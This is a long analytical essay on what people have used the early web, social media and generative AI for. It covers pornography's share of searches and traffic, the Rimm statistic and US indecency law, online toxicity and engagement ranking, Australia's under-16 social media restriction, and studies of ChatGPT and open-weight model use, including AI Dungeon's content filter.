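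| Year | Searches per day | Sexual share | Sexual searches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24 million (AltaVista) | 16.8%, from 1997 | 4 million |
| 2001 | 120 million (Google) | 8.5% | 10 million |
| 2006 | 200 million (Google) | 4%, the upper limit for 2005 | 8 million |
| 2012 | 3.3 billion (Google) | 4%, assumed unchanged | 130 million |

The first three rows do not prove that the number of sexual searches rose. AltaVista was one of several large search engines in 1998. If it handled a fifth of all searches, people made about 20 million sexual searches a day across all engines. Google had 57% of the market in 2006, so people made about 350 million searches a day in total, of which 4%, or 14 million, were sexual. On those assumptions, the number of sexual searches fell between 1998 and 2006.

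There is much less doubt about 2012. Google alone would have had fewer than 20 million sexual searches a day only if they made up less than 0.6% of its searches, and every estimate of that share is much higher. Sexual searching was therefore not a passing phase.

The growing number of women online can explain only part of the fall in the sexual share. Ogas pointed to it as a cause, according to Vice's *How Much of the Internet Is Porn*. Men made up 72% of the British audience for pornographic sites in 2024, which implies that they were about 2.6 times as likely as women to visit one. If that ratio held in the 1990s, a web that went from entirely male to half female would have lost about 30% of its sexual share. Excite's share fell by more than half in two years, and some of its users were certainly women already in 1997.

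Laumann's idea that early users were merely curious doesn't explain much either, because experienced users should then have lost interest. But in a British panel reported by Daily Research News Online, people who had got online at home before 1997 were 14.1% of internet users and 18.5% of visitors to pornographic sites. The larger cause was probably that the web had become useful for more things by 1999, including shopping, for which it had offered little in 1997.

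### Pornography's share of use today

Searches are an imperfect measure of use, because someone who knows a site's address does not need to search for it. The best recent evidence on web use itself comes from Google's Chrome browser. *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from several hundred million users who had agreed to share their browsing history. On average across 45 countries in February 2022, adult sites took up 18% of the time people spent on the 10,000 most popular sites in mobile browsers, more than any other category. The true figure may be higher, since the data leave out private browsing.

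Pornography makes up a far smaller share of everything people do online. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in *Online Nation 2024 Report* (2024) that 29% of online adults visited a pornographic service in May 2024. Visitors spent an average of 93 minutes a month on such services in the first half of that year, or 27 minutes a month averaged across all online adults. Those adults were online for 4 hours 20 minutes a day, or 7,800 minutes a month, so pornography took up about 0.35% of their time online. This counts only dedicated services, not pornography on sites such as X.

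The two figures differ about fiftyfold mainly because they are shares of different totals. Ofcom's data include apps, where phone users now watch videos, send messages and read social media, while the Chrome data mostly leave them out. Apple and Google keep pornography out of their app stores, so it stayed in the browser while much other phone use moved to apps. Mobile browser data alone would therefore make pornography seem as prominent online as it was in the web's first years.

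The number of people who use pornography has been steady over the past decade, so sexual content looks like a lasting trait of the web. *Characterizing web pornography consumption* (2019), which does not cover the early web, used broadband measurements to show that 12% of subscribers visited pornographic sites on any given day, with no change from 2014 to 2017. Ofcom's 29% for 2024 was the same as in 2023 and close to the 31% of 2022. Even after Britain began requiring strict age checks in July 2025, sites that had introduced them drew 7.8 million British visitors a day, according to Ofcom's *Online Nation Report 2025*.

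### Martin Rimm and the 83.5% figure

Time's issue of 3 July 1995, published two years before the first Excite log, had a shocked child on its cover and the headline "Cyberporn". As *Census and Property* recounts, the magazine reported that 83.5% of the digitised images on Usenet newsgroups were pornographic, a much more alarming figure than those from the Excite logs. Usenet was a network of public discussion groups, older than the web. The figure came from Martin Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, whose article had just appeared in the Georgetown Law Journal.

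The 83.5% figure covered only images that people had posted to Usenet newsgroups for sharing pictures. Most Usenet messages were text, and Time's article reported that pornographic images were about 3% of all Usenet messages. It also reported that Usenet was 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about 0.35% of internet traffic. People repeated the 83.5% without saying what it was a percentage of, until it became a false claim about the whole internet.

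Rimm's article also covered 917,410 pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips from private bulletin boards, which customers dialled directly and which were not part of the internet. Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, noted that most of Rimm's data came from 68 "adult" boards. Data from boards that specialised in pornography does not show how common it was elsewhere.

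The marketing scholars Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak criticised the study in *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (1995), objecting to its generalising from such sources. EFF reports their estimate that explicit material on Usenet was less than half of 1% of all traffic. Hoffman had warned Time's reporter before publication, but according to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, the article did not mention that anyone had raised serious doubts.

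The critics' figure is also unreliable, because it multiplies a share of messages by a share of data, and picture files are much bigger than text. If a pornographic image were twenty times the size of the average other message, images making up 3% of messages would account for about 38% of Usenet's data and over 4% of all internet traffic. But the critics were right about the main point. Usenet as a whole carried only 11.5% of internet traffic, so nothing on it could have made up most of that traffic.

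Pornography was not a marginal interest on the early web, although Time's alarm about it was a moral panic. One in six Excite queries in 1997 was sexual. A share of traffic below 1% would not have shown this level of interest.

### The Communications Decency Act and Section 230

Senator James Exon, who sponsored the internet provisions of the 1996 Act, repeated Rimm's statistics on the Senate floor, according to *The Barnum of Cyberporn*. But the Senate had approved his bill by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June 1995, before the Time cover appeared, so the panic did not create it. Steve Shapiro, the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union, told Christensen that the affair "fed into an already existing impulse to control the Internet".

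The resulting Communications Decency Act threatened up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" material to a person under 18, or displayed "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Websites had no cheap way to check ages, so many could have complied only by removing the material for adults as well. On 26 June 1997, the Supreme Court struck down these rules in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* because they suppressed much speech that adults had a right to send and receive. It left in place the ban on obscenity, a much narrower category.

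The court also refused to treat the internet like broadcasting. Judges had let officials take away John Brinkley's radio licence partly because frequencies were scarce, but the internet had no such shortage. Internet users also rarely came across explicit material by accident, whereas a radio listener could tune in halfway through a programme.

Section 230, which Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden had added to the same law, survived because the lawsuit did not challenge it. As a result, a law intended to restrict indecent material online ended up mainly protecting the companies that carried users' content. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what someone else posts. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its boards. That gave companies a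 reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed that reason by protecting services whether they left most material up or took it down in good faith. It does not protect them from federal criminal law or copyright claims.

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial websites and accepted a credit card as proof of age. Hoffman told the court in *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman* that the new law shared some of the earlier law's problems. The Sun Journal reported that the Supreme Court blocked the act in 2004 and suggested that filtering software might work better. Stark then tested the filters and found that the strictest blocked 91% of pornographic pages in the search indexes, but also about 23% of harmless ones. Since only 1.1% of indexed pages were pornographic, that filter would have blocked about 22 harmless pages for each pornographic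 one.

No federal indecency rule was in force while Excite's sexual share was halving, so regulation cannot explain the fall.

### Does pornography drive new media?

Some writers credit sexual content with the web's success because it was so prominent in the early years. *Pornography Drives Technology* (Johnson, 1996) makes the same claim about nearly every medium from movable type to the internet, and describes online pornographers as explorers who prepare the way for everyone else. Movable type is a poor example, since erotic fiction made up at most about 1% of early printed editions.

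The historian Jonathan Coopersmith defends a narrower version. In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (2000), he argues that pornography helped to spread video recorders, camcorders, France's Minitel terminals and the internet, because it gave people a reason to buy them while they were still expensive. Customers also gained privacy. According to American Heritage's summary of his work, pornographers used photography and film almost immediately, but pornography began to influence technology itself only in the later twentieth century.

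Coopersmith's historical evidence shows that pornography was on sale early and that people paid for it, but not that these technologies would have spread more slowly without it. Testing that would require comparing similar places with and without pornography, as economists did with radio and television signals. The search figures also count against pornography as a cause of the web's later growth. Daily searches rose by 96 million between the 1998 and 2001 rows of the table, and only about 6 million of the additional searches were sexual. Pornography could still have mattered before 1997, but there are no comparable logs from that period.

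Mobile phones went through the same process. In 2006, nearly one in five Google searches from phones was for adult material, according to eWeek (2006), about the same share as on Excite nine years earlier. Two years later, Kamvar, Kellar and colleagues found in *Computers and iPhones and Mobile Phones, oh my!* that the adult share was still 11.6 percentage points higher on ordinary phones than on computers. On iPhones, people searched for much the same things as on computers, which Kamvar and colleagues attribute to the iPhone's better keyboard and browser. A high share of sexual content may often mean that a technology does not yet work well for other uses.

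Pornography is certainly not necessary for a medium to spread, since radio and television both spread quickly without it.

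## Social media since 2003

Pornography gave the early web its reputation, but most of the big social platforms banned it early on. People used MySpace (2003), Facebook (2004) and YouTube (2005) mainly to present themselves to friends and to share things that amused them. The platforms still got a bad reputation, because critics thought the posts were trivial and parents feared that strangers would use the sites to find their children.

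### Profiles, clips and "pointless babble"

The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin examined a random sample of teenagers' 2006 MySpace profiles in *Personal information of adolescents on the Internet* (2008). Of these profiles, 57% had a photograph of the owner, 28% named a school and 9% gave a full name. Only 0.3% gave a telephone number, and about 5% showed the owner in swimwear or underwear.

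YouTube's first video is a 19-second clip of one of its founders at San Diego Zoo, remarking on how long the elephants' trunks are. When the computer scientists Xu Cheng, Cameron Dale and Jiangchuan Liu collected data on the site in 2007, users had filed 23% of videos under music, 18% under entertainment and 12% under comedy, measured by number of uploads rather than views.

The best-known count of what people posted on early social media dates from August 2009, when Twitter was three years old. Pear Analytics, a market research firm in Texas, sampled 2,000 public tweets and classed 811 as "pointless babble", such as "I am eating a sandwich now", according to *40 percent of Twitter messages 'pointless babble'* (2009). CIO reports that conversation made up 38%, posts passed on from other users 9%, self-promotion 6%, and spam and news just under 4% each.

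The firm sampled tweets only between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. over ten days, and Crikey (2009) complained that the categories were subjective and poorly defined. In a post reprinted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, the social media researcher danah boyd asked people to stop dismissing Twitter on the grounds that most of its users were there to be sociable. Her objection is fair, since a remark about lunch may interest the sender's friends even if it interests nobody else. Babble and conversation together made up 78% of the sample, so early Twitter was mostly small talk, which is neither sensational nor harmful.

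Small talk no longer dominates the biggest platforms. In his November 2025 ruling on the American government's antitrust case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent much of the rest watching videos picked by an algorithm, mostly from strangers and some now made with AI. The most harmless kind of early content therefore lost share most clearly, partly because friends increasingly chat in private messaging apps instead.

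### Predators and bullying

American politicians treated sexual predators as the main danger of MySpace. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to require schools and libraries that received federal internet subsidies to block children's access to social networking sites, but the bill never became law.

Surveys from those years suggest the danger was shrinking. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire interviewed about 1,500 internet users aged 10 to 17 in each of 2000, 2005 and 2010. The share who had received an unwanted sexual approach online in the past year fell from 19% to 13% to 9%, while the share who had been harassed online rose from 6% to 9% to 11%. The group's study of arrests, *Online "Predators" and Their Victims* (2008), found that only 5% of offenders had pretended to be teenagers. Most victims were adolescents who knew they were talking to an adult.

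Bullying remains a worry. The editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites an Australian survey in which more than half of children aged 10 to 15 had been bullied online and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. The survey probably used broader definitions than the American surveys, so its figures do not show that either problem has grown since 2010.

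Few people in 2006 imagined the financial sextortion of the 2020s, in which organised criminals pose as girls, persuade teenage boys to send a nude picture and threaten to publish it unless they pay. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of this crime in the United States, received 10,731 in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023. Greater awareness may explain some of the increase. The alarm over MySpace was exaggerated, but it would also have been wrong to conclude in 2010 that the danger from strangers was fading.

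### Hostile comments, 1989 to 2023

Of the early complaints, hostile talk has been measured over the longest period. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. They scored the comments with Google's Perspective, a program that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. They counted comments that scored above 0.6 as toxic.

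| Platform | Years covered | Datasets | Share of comments that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 4 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 3 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 3 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 3 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 3 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 1 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 3 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 5 | 1–9% |

Voat and Gab had few rules and attracted people who disliked moderation elsewhere. On the other platforms, the toxic share was below 10% in every dataset except the one from Telegram's conspiracy channels, where it was 12%.

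Avalle and colleagues also found that longer conversations were more toxic in almost every dataset. But the share of toxic comments stayed roughly level from the beginning of a conversation to its end, and people dropped out of toxic and non-toxic conversations at much the same rate. Disagreement is a likely reason longer conversations were more toxic. In the four datasets where the team could estimate users' politics from the news outlets they followed or shared, longer conversations had a wider mix of political views as well as more toxicity.

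The figures support treating hostile talk as a lasting trait. In discussions of news, 9% of comments were toxic both on Usenet between 1992 and 2005 and on Reddit in 2018, compared with 7% on Twitter and YouTube and 6% on Facebook. But the Usenet news sample contains about 56,000 toxic comments from 13 years, while the Facebook one contains about 22 million from seven. Neither sample covers a whole platform, but the difference suggests how much the number of toxic comments can grow while their share stays about the same.

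The study is weaker evidence about the early years than its 34-year span suggests. Comments on Facebook news pages make up three quarters of the data, and Usenet about 1%. In one of the four Usenet groups, longer conversations were less toxic, and in another the result was sensitive to small scoring errors. The pattern before 2005 therefore depends largely on two newsgroups. The Facebook data start in 2009, the Twitter data start in 2010, and MySpace is not included. The study therefore cannot show whether people were politer when most of them were writing to friends. It does include one failed platform, Voat, which closed in 2020 and was the most toxic platform in the study.

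Automatic scoring adds further uncertainty. Perspective was trained mainly on recent writing, so it may miss insults that were common in the 1990s. It also handles irony and private jokes badly. Two other programs gave similar results, though they may share the same faults. On the stricter platforms, moderators had probably deleted some of the worst comments before anyone collected them.

Other large studies found more change. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) examined nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed on either site, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. The link between a conversation's length and its toxicity also varies in strength. A small early study of GitHub, where programmers work on shared code,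 found a median of 11 comments in toxic conversations and 6 in others. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) examined 124,757 conversations, of which 946 (0.8%) were toxic, and found a median of 4 comments in toxic conversations and 3 in others.

Andrea Baronchelli, one of Avalle's co-authors, told City St George's that people pay too much attention to particular platforms and forget human nature. His own data suggest that platforms matter too, since the toxic share ranged from 1% in Reddit's science forum to 19% on Voat. *From toxicity to conformity* (Alvisi, Popa and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 500 million Telegram messages, found that most users match the toxicity of the chat they are in. Some hostility seems permanent wherever strangers argue, but its level depends heavily on local rules and habits.

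### Ranking by engagement

Facebook at first had no feed, so users visited their friends' pages one at a time. Twitter showed posts in chronological order until 2016. Both now rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares and similar reactions. They estimate how likely a user is to react to a post in each way, multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results.

In the ranking code that Twitter released in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The photograph's score from those two reactions is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5, or 0.077. If the same user has a 2% chance of liking a political insult and a 2% chance of replying to it, the insult scores 0.28. It ranks well above the photograph, although the user is five times as likely to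 like the photograph. Avalle and colleagues found that likes did not increase with toxicity, but that conversations were usually most toxic when comments were arriving fastest. Giving replies more weight than likes is therefore likely to promote arguments.

Publishers had also learned to chase reactions. Upworthy, a website specialising in uplifting stories, wrote several headlines for each story and tested them on random groups of readers. Claire Robertson and colleagues, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), analysed about 105,000 of these versions, which readers had seen 370 million times between 2013 and 2015. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%. Since readers clicked about 1.5% of the time, one more negative word brought roughly 35 extra clicks per 100,000 views.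 The gain is small, but an editor who always picks the headline with the most clicks will end up with a gloomier site. Words expressing sadness attracted clicks, but words expressing fear slightly reduced them.

The best evidence on the effects of ranking comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025). The study compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for about 800 users with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the opposing side, compared with 38%. Users said the ranked posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts in the ranked feed. Ranking posts by what users said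 they wanted reduced the anger but may have shown them more posts they agreed with.

These differences are moderate. More than half of the political posts were angry even without ranking, because users had chosen to follow the people who wrote them. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) also found demand for poor material. Across more than 10 million posts on seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality news drew more engagement than the same user's links to better sources.

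Ranking also changes what people decide to post. In 2018 Facebook began to give more weight to comments and reshares. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, one European political party told the company that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook, and the figure is its own estimate, but the party was describing a change in what it posted, which researchers cannot detect by studying users' feeds.

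In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues tested whether angry political posts affect the people who read them. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. The extension showed them either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with fewer such posts and colder with more.

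In a larger experiment in 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. Polarization did not change, although people on Facebook saw less uncivil material. The two results are compatible, because removing the ranking also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which may have cancelled out the benefit of greater civility. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much people saw of the posts they suspected of increasing polarization, but they measured the effect after a week, and nobody knows whether it would last.

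### Facebook and ethnic violence

People who raised early alarms about social media did not mention armies. In August 2017, when Facebook was 13 years old and social media's early period was nearly over, Myanmar's army began killing and expelling the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and the company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much of the violence in Rwanda was caused by radio, but nobody has made a similar estimate for Facebook in Myanmar.

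*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, studied Germany, where the violence was on a much smaller scale. It compared towns with more and fewer Facebook users. When hostile posts about refugees became more common nationally, attacks on refugees increased more in the towns with more users. The link weakened during local internet outages, which is good evidence that Facebook itself played a part.

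### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The strongest evidence of harm to mental health comes from Facebook's first two and a half years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, used a national survey of students' health to compare changes at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that were still waiting. Hennigan and colleagues' study of television and crime made the same kind of comparison.

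Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues put at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Reports of depression and anxiety rose, and more students said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effects were larger among students more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus, so the likely cause was seeing other people's apparently happier lives.

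This early Facebook had no like button, no smartphone app and, until September 2006, no news feed. The harm came from friends' profiles and photographs, which a count of toxic, false or sexual posts would have missed. It also came immediately, so it does not fit the pattern of delayed harm. The study can't show what twenty years of use does, because all the colleges soon had Facebook and no comparison group remained. Today's version may be worse for students, or they may have learned to take other people's photographs less seriously.

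An average effect of this size also fits the wider research. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

### How many people see misinformation

After the 2016 US election, many commentators blamed false stories on social media for Donald Trump's victory. Ceren Budak and colleagues replied in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that most people see very little false or inflammatory material, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group who already hold extreme views and look for such material. One study behind this argument, by Nir Grinberg and colleagues, found that 1% of American voters on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 campaign.

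This is convincing about the average user, but serious harm is possible even when average exposure is low, since a few people may be enough to commit violence. Budak and colleagues recognise this and want platforms to be accountable for the most exposed users. They also note that there is much less evidence from countries outside the United States and western Europe, such as Myanmar.

Counts of false stories can also miss the misleading material that matters most. In a 2024 paper, Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts, one of Budak's co-authors, studied links about Covid vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 0.3% of the views. A single accurate Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination reached nearly 55 million people, more than six times the views of all the flagged stories combined. Allen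 and colleagues estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on vaccines reduced willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged ones did. That estimate relies on survey experiments about intentions, so the real effect on vaccination is less certain. But it suggests that exposure to outright falsehood is low partly because the category is narrow.

### Australia's under-16 restriction

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law covers ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalties. Children can still watch whatever is visible without an account. Social Media Today reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first months. Only about two million Australians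 are aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or no longer in use.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by the national regulator, eSafety, gives a better idea of what changed. It surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the law took effect and about three months later.

| | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
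| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most others their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Among the children who still had accounts, half said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Another 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, software that hides a user's location.

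Children's sleep, self-esteem and wellbeing did not change. The rise in messaging may be an early case of displacement. The shares of children using Pinterest and BeReal, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, also grew. But the survey had no comparison group, and its two rounds fell at different times of the school year, which could affect how often children message their friends.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should differ little except in whether the law applied to them. They found no detectable difference in daily use or time spent, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. But the study could only have detected a very large effect, because the researchers chose its sample size on the assumption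 that the law would halve daily use from 90% to 45%. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so a moderate effect is possible. Selfie-based age checks also can't reliably distinguish someone aged 15 years and 11 months from someone who has just turned 16, which would make any difference at the boundary harder to detect.

The government defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Commenting on the study, Amrit Kaur Purba said that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one", as quoted in Psychiatric News. Most children kept using the platforms, so their unchanged wellbeing is weak evidence of what a working restriction would do.

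Better age checks may not be enough. *Why Bans Fail* (BFI, 2026) reports that about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds in a separate survey complied with the ban. The revised study, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), found that teenagers wanted two in three of their peers to comply before they would, and that they saw those who complied as less popular. Two months later, compliance had fallen to about 5%. The eSafety survey was slightly more hopeful, as the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Britain announced plans for a similar restriction in June 2026, before anyone knew whether such a change in attitudes would be enough to make one work.

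## What people use generative AI for

Most people who use ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, ask it for ordinary help with writing, learning and everyday problems. The best evidence is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. By July 2025, when its data end, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. OpenAI could sample its users' messages directly, whereas researchers studying the early web had to infer what people wanted from a few days of search logs.

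### A year of ChatGPT messages

The team sampled more than a million conversations from OpenAI's consumer plans, leaving out business accounts and users who had given their age as under 18. OpenAI's GPT-5 model sorted the messages one at a time, using the ten previous messages as context, and none of the researchers read them. The team checked the model's labels against human judgements of messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

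*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) includes the short instruction given to the model that classified messages as work or non-work. The instruction gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The model had no information about the user's job, so it would probably have misclassified the second question if a dermatologist had asked it for work.

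| Type of message | Share in mid-2024 | Share in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related, on any topic | 47% | 27% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |

Work messages grew 3.4-fold, but their share fell because non-work messages grew eightfold. Most of this shift came from existing users, whose use of ChatGPT became more personal over time.

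Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, was the largest topic in mid-2025, at 29%. About two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise text the user supplied rather than write new text.

Companionship was rare: 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. An article in Harvard Business Review had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI in 2025, but that ranking was based on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to discuss an intimate conversation with a chatbot than a request to shorten an email.

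Even uses that make up a small share of ChatGPT's traffic account for millions of messages a day. Based on the daily total in the title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users were sending about 48 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection, and 10 million in games and role-play.

The role-play figure is also weak evidence about demand, because ChatGPT refused most sexual role-play. OpenAI has a commercial interest in appearing useful and respectable, and it publishes only summary figures, so outsiders cannot check how its model classified the messages.

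### Donated conversations and surveys

The most useful independent check on OpenAI's figures is a study with the same title as OpenAI's paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The participants did paid piecework online and two thirds of them were men, so they do not represent their countries, but their topics were close to those in OpenAI's global figures. Personal matters made up 55 to 64% of conversations, depending on the country, and coursework was about as common as work.

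The share of conversations in which people expressed feelings or reflections grew from a few per cent to about a fifth. Between a user's first three active months and last three, this share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of users.

The level of that share is unreliable, because people who checked the software's labels found that only 35% of the conversations it had called expressive actually were. If a fifth of conversations carry the label, about 7% may be expressive, plus any that the software missed. One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that almost all also contained a request. For instance, a student in Pakistan described the pressure of exams and asked whether working only near deadlines was "practically good or bad". People seem to be telling ChatGPT more about themselves, mostly to get better answers.

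After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, messages about making, analysing or finding images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. They were the fastest-growing type of message but still less common than requests for guidance, writing or information. In August 2026 Deming reviewed all the usage studies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published, including the one he helped to write, and concluded that most people use AI for ordinary help with everyday problems.

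Each assistant attracts somewhat different people. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* compares programming's share of ChatGPT messages (4.2%) with its share of work-related conversations on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot (33%). This exaggerates the gap, because the first figure covers all messages and the second covers only work. Technical help made up about 10% of ChatGPT's work messages, so programming's share of work use was perhaps three times as large on Claude.

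Emotional use looks much more common in surveys than in OpenAI's data. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) found that 27% of American adults who go online make significant emotional or social use of AI. In a British government survey of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

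These surveys count people rather than messages, so a third of the public can have turned to AI for emotional support even though only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent an average of about 25 messages a week each in mid-2025. At 1.9%, that is about one such message per user every two weeks. If only a third of users sent any, they averaged about three every two weeks.

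### Role-play on open-weight models

Role-play is far more prominent outside the main assistants. The company OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many providers. Its study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, *State of AI* (2026), analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. About 30% of recent tokens went through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Role-play made up 52% of the tokens on those models, and programming 15 to 20%.

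Multiplying the two percentages puts role-play on open-weight models at about 16% of all OpenRouter traffic, excluding any role-play on proprietary models. That is about forty times role-play's share of ChatGPT messages, but most of the gap could be because the OpenRouter figure counts tokens instead of messages or users.

A language model has no memory between requests, so an app usually resends the whole conversation with every new message. Suppose each message and its reply add 300 tokens. The first exchange uses 300 tokens, the second uses 600 because it includes the first, and the hundredth uses 30,000. A role-player who exchanges 100 messages in an evening uses about 1.5 million tokens in total, while someone who exchanges ten uses 16,500. If every role-player were like the first person and everyone else like the second, role-players could be 1.2% of users and account for 52% of tokens.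 Real apps often drop the oldest messages to save money, which would make the difference smaller.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, in that many are developers of small apps. Open-weight models suit role-play because they are cheap and their makers cannot enforce content rules on someone else's computer. The study is good evidence that role-play is a major use of open-weight models, but it doesn't show how many people role-play.

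Both firms had a financial interest in the results. OpenRouter earns money when developers use many different models, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenRouter and in Character.AI, a role-play service. Andreessen Horowitz's own page, *State of AI*, asks why role-play is "so dominant across models" and predicts which kinds of company will win. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the study's forecasts, but they don't make its token counts wrong.

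### Sexual role-play from AI Dungeon to Grok

Sexual role-play with language models is older than ChatGPT. In December 2019, the student Nick Walton released AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player typed an action and a language model continued the story. A security researcher who found a flaw in 2021 that exposed players' private stories estimated that about a third of them were sexually explicit.

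By April 2021, the paid version of AI Dungeon ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. That month, after OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children, the game's developer, Latitude, introduced a filter. The filter also blocked innocent phrases such as "an 8-year-old laptop", and players were angry to learn that staff might read their private stories. Some moved to NovelAI, a rival that launched that June, ran on an open-weight model and promised not to filter what people wrote. This is another example of displacement, like John Brinkley's radio station, but the move took only weeks and did not require a transmitter.

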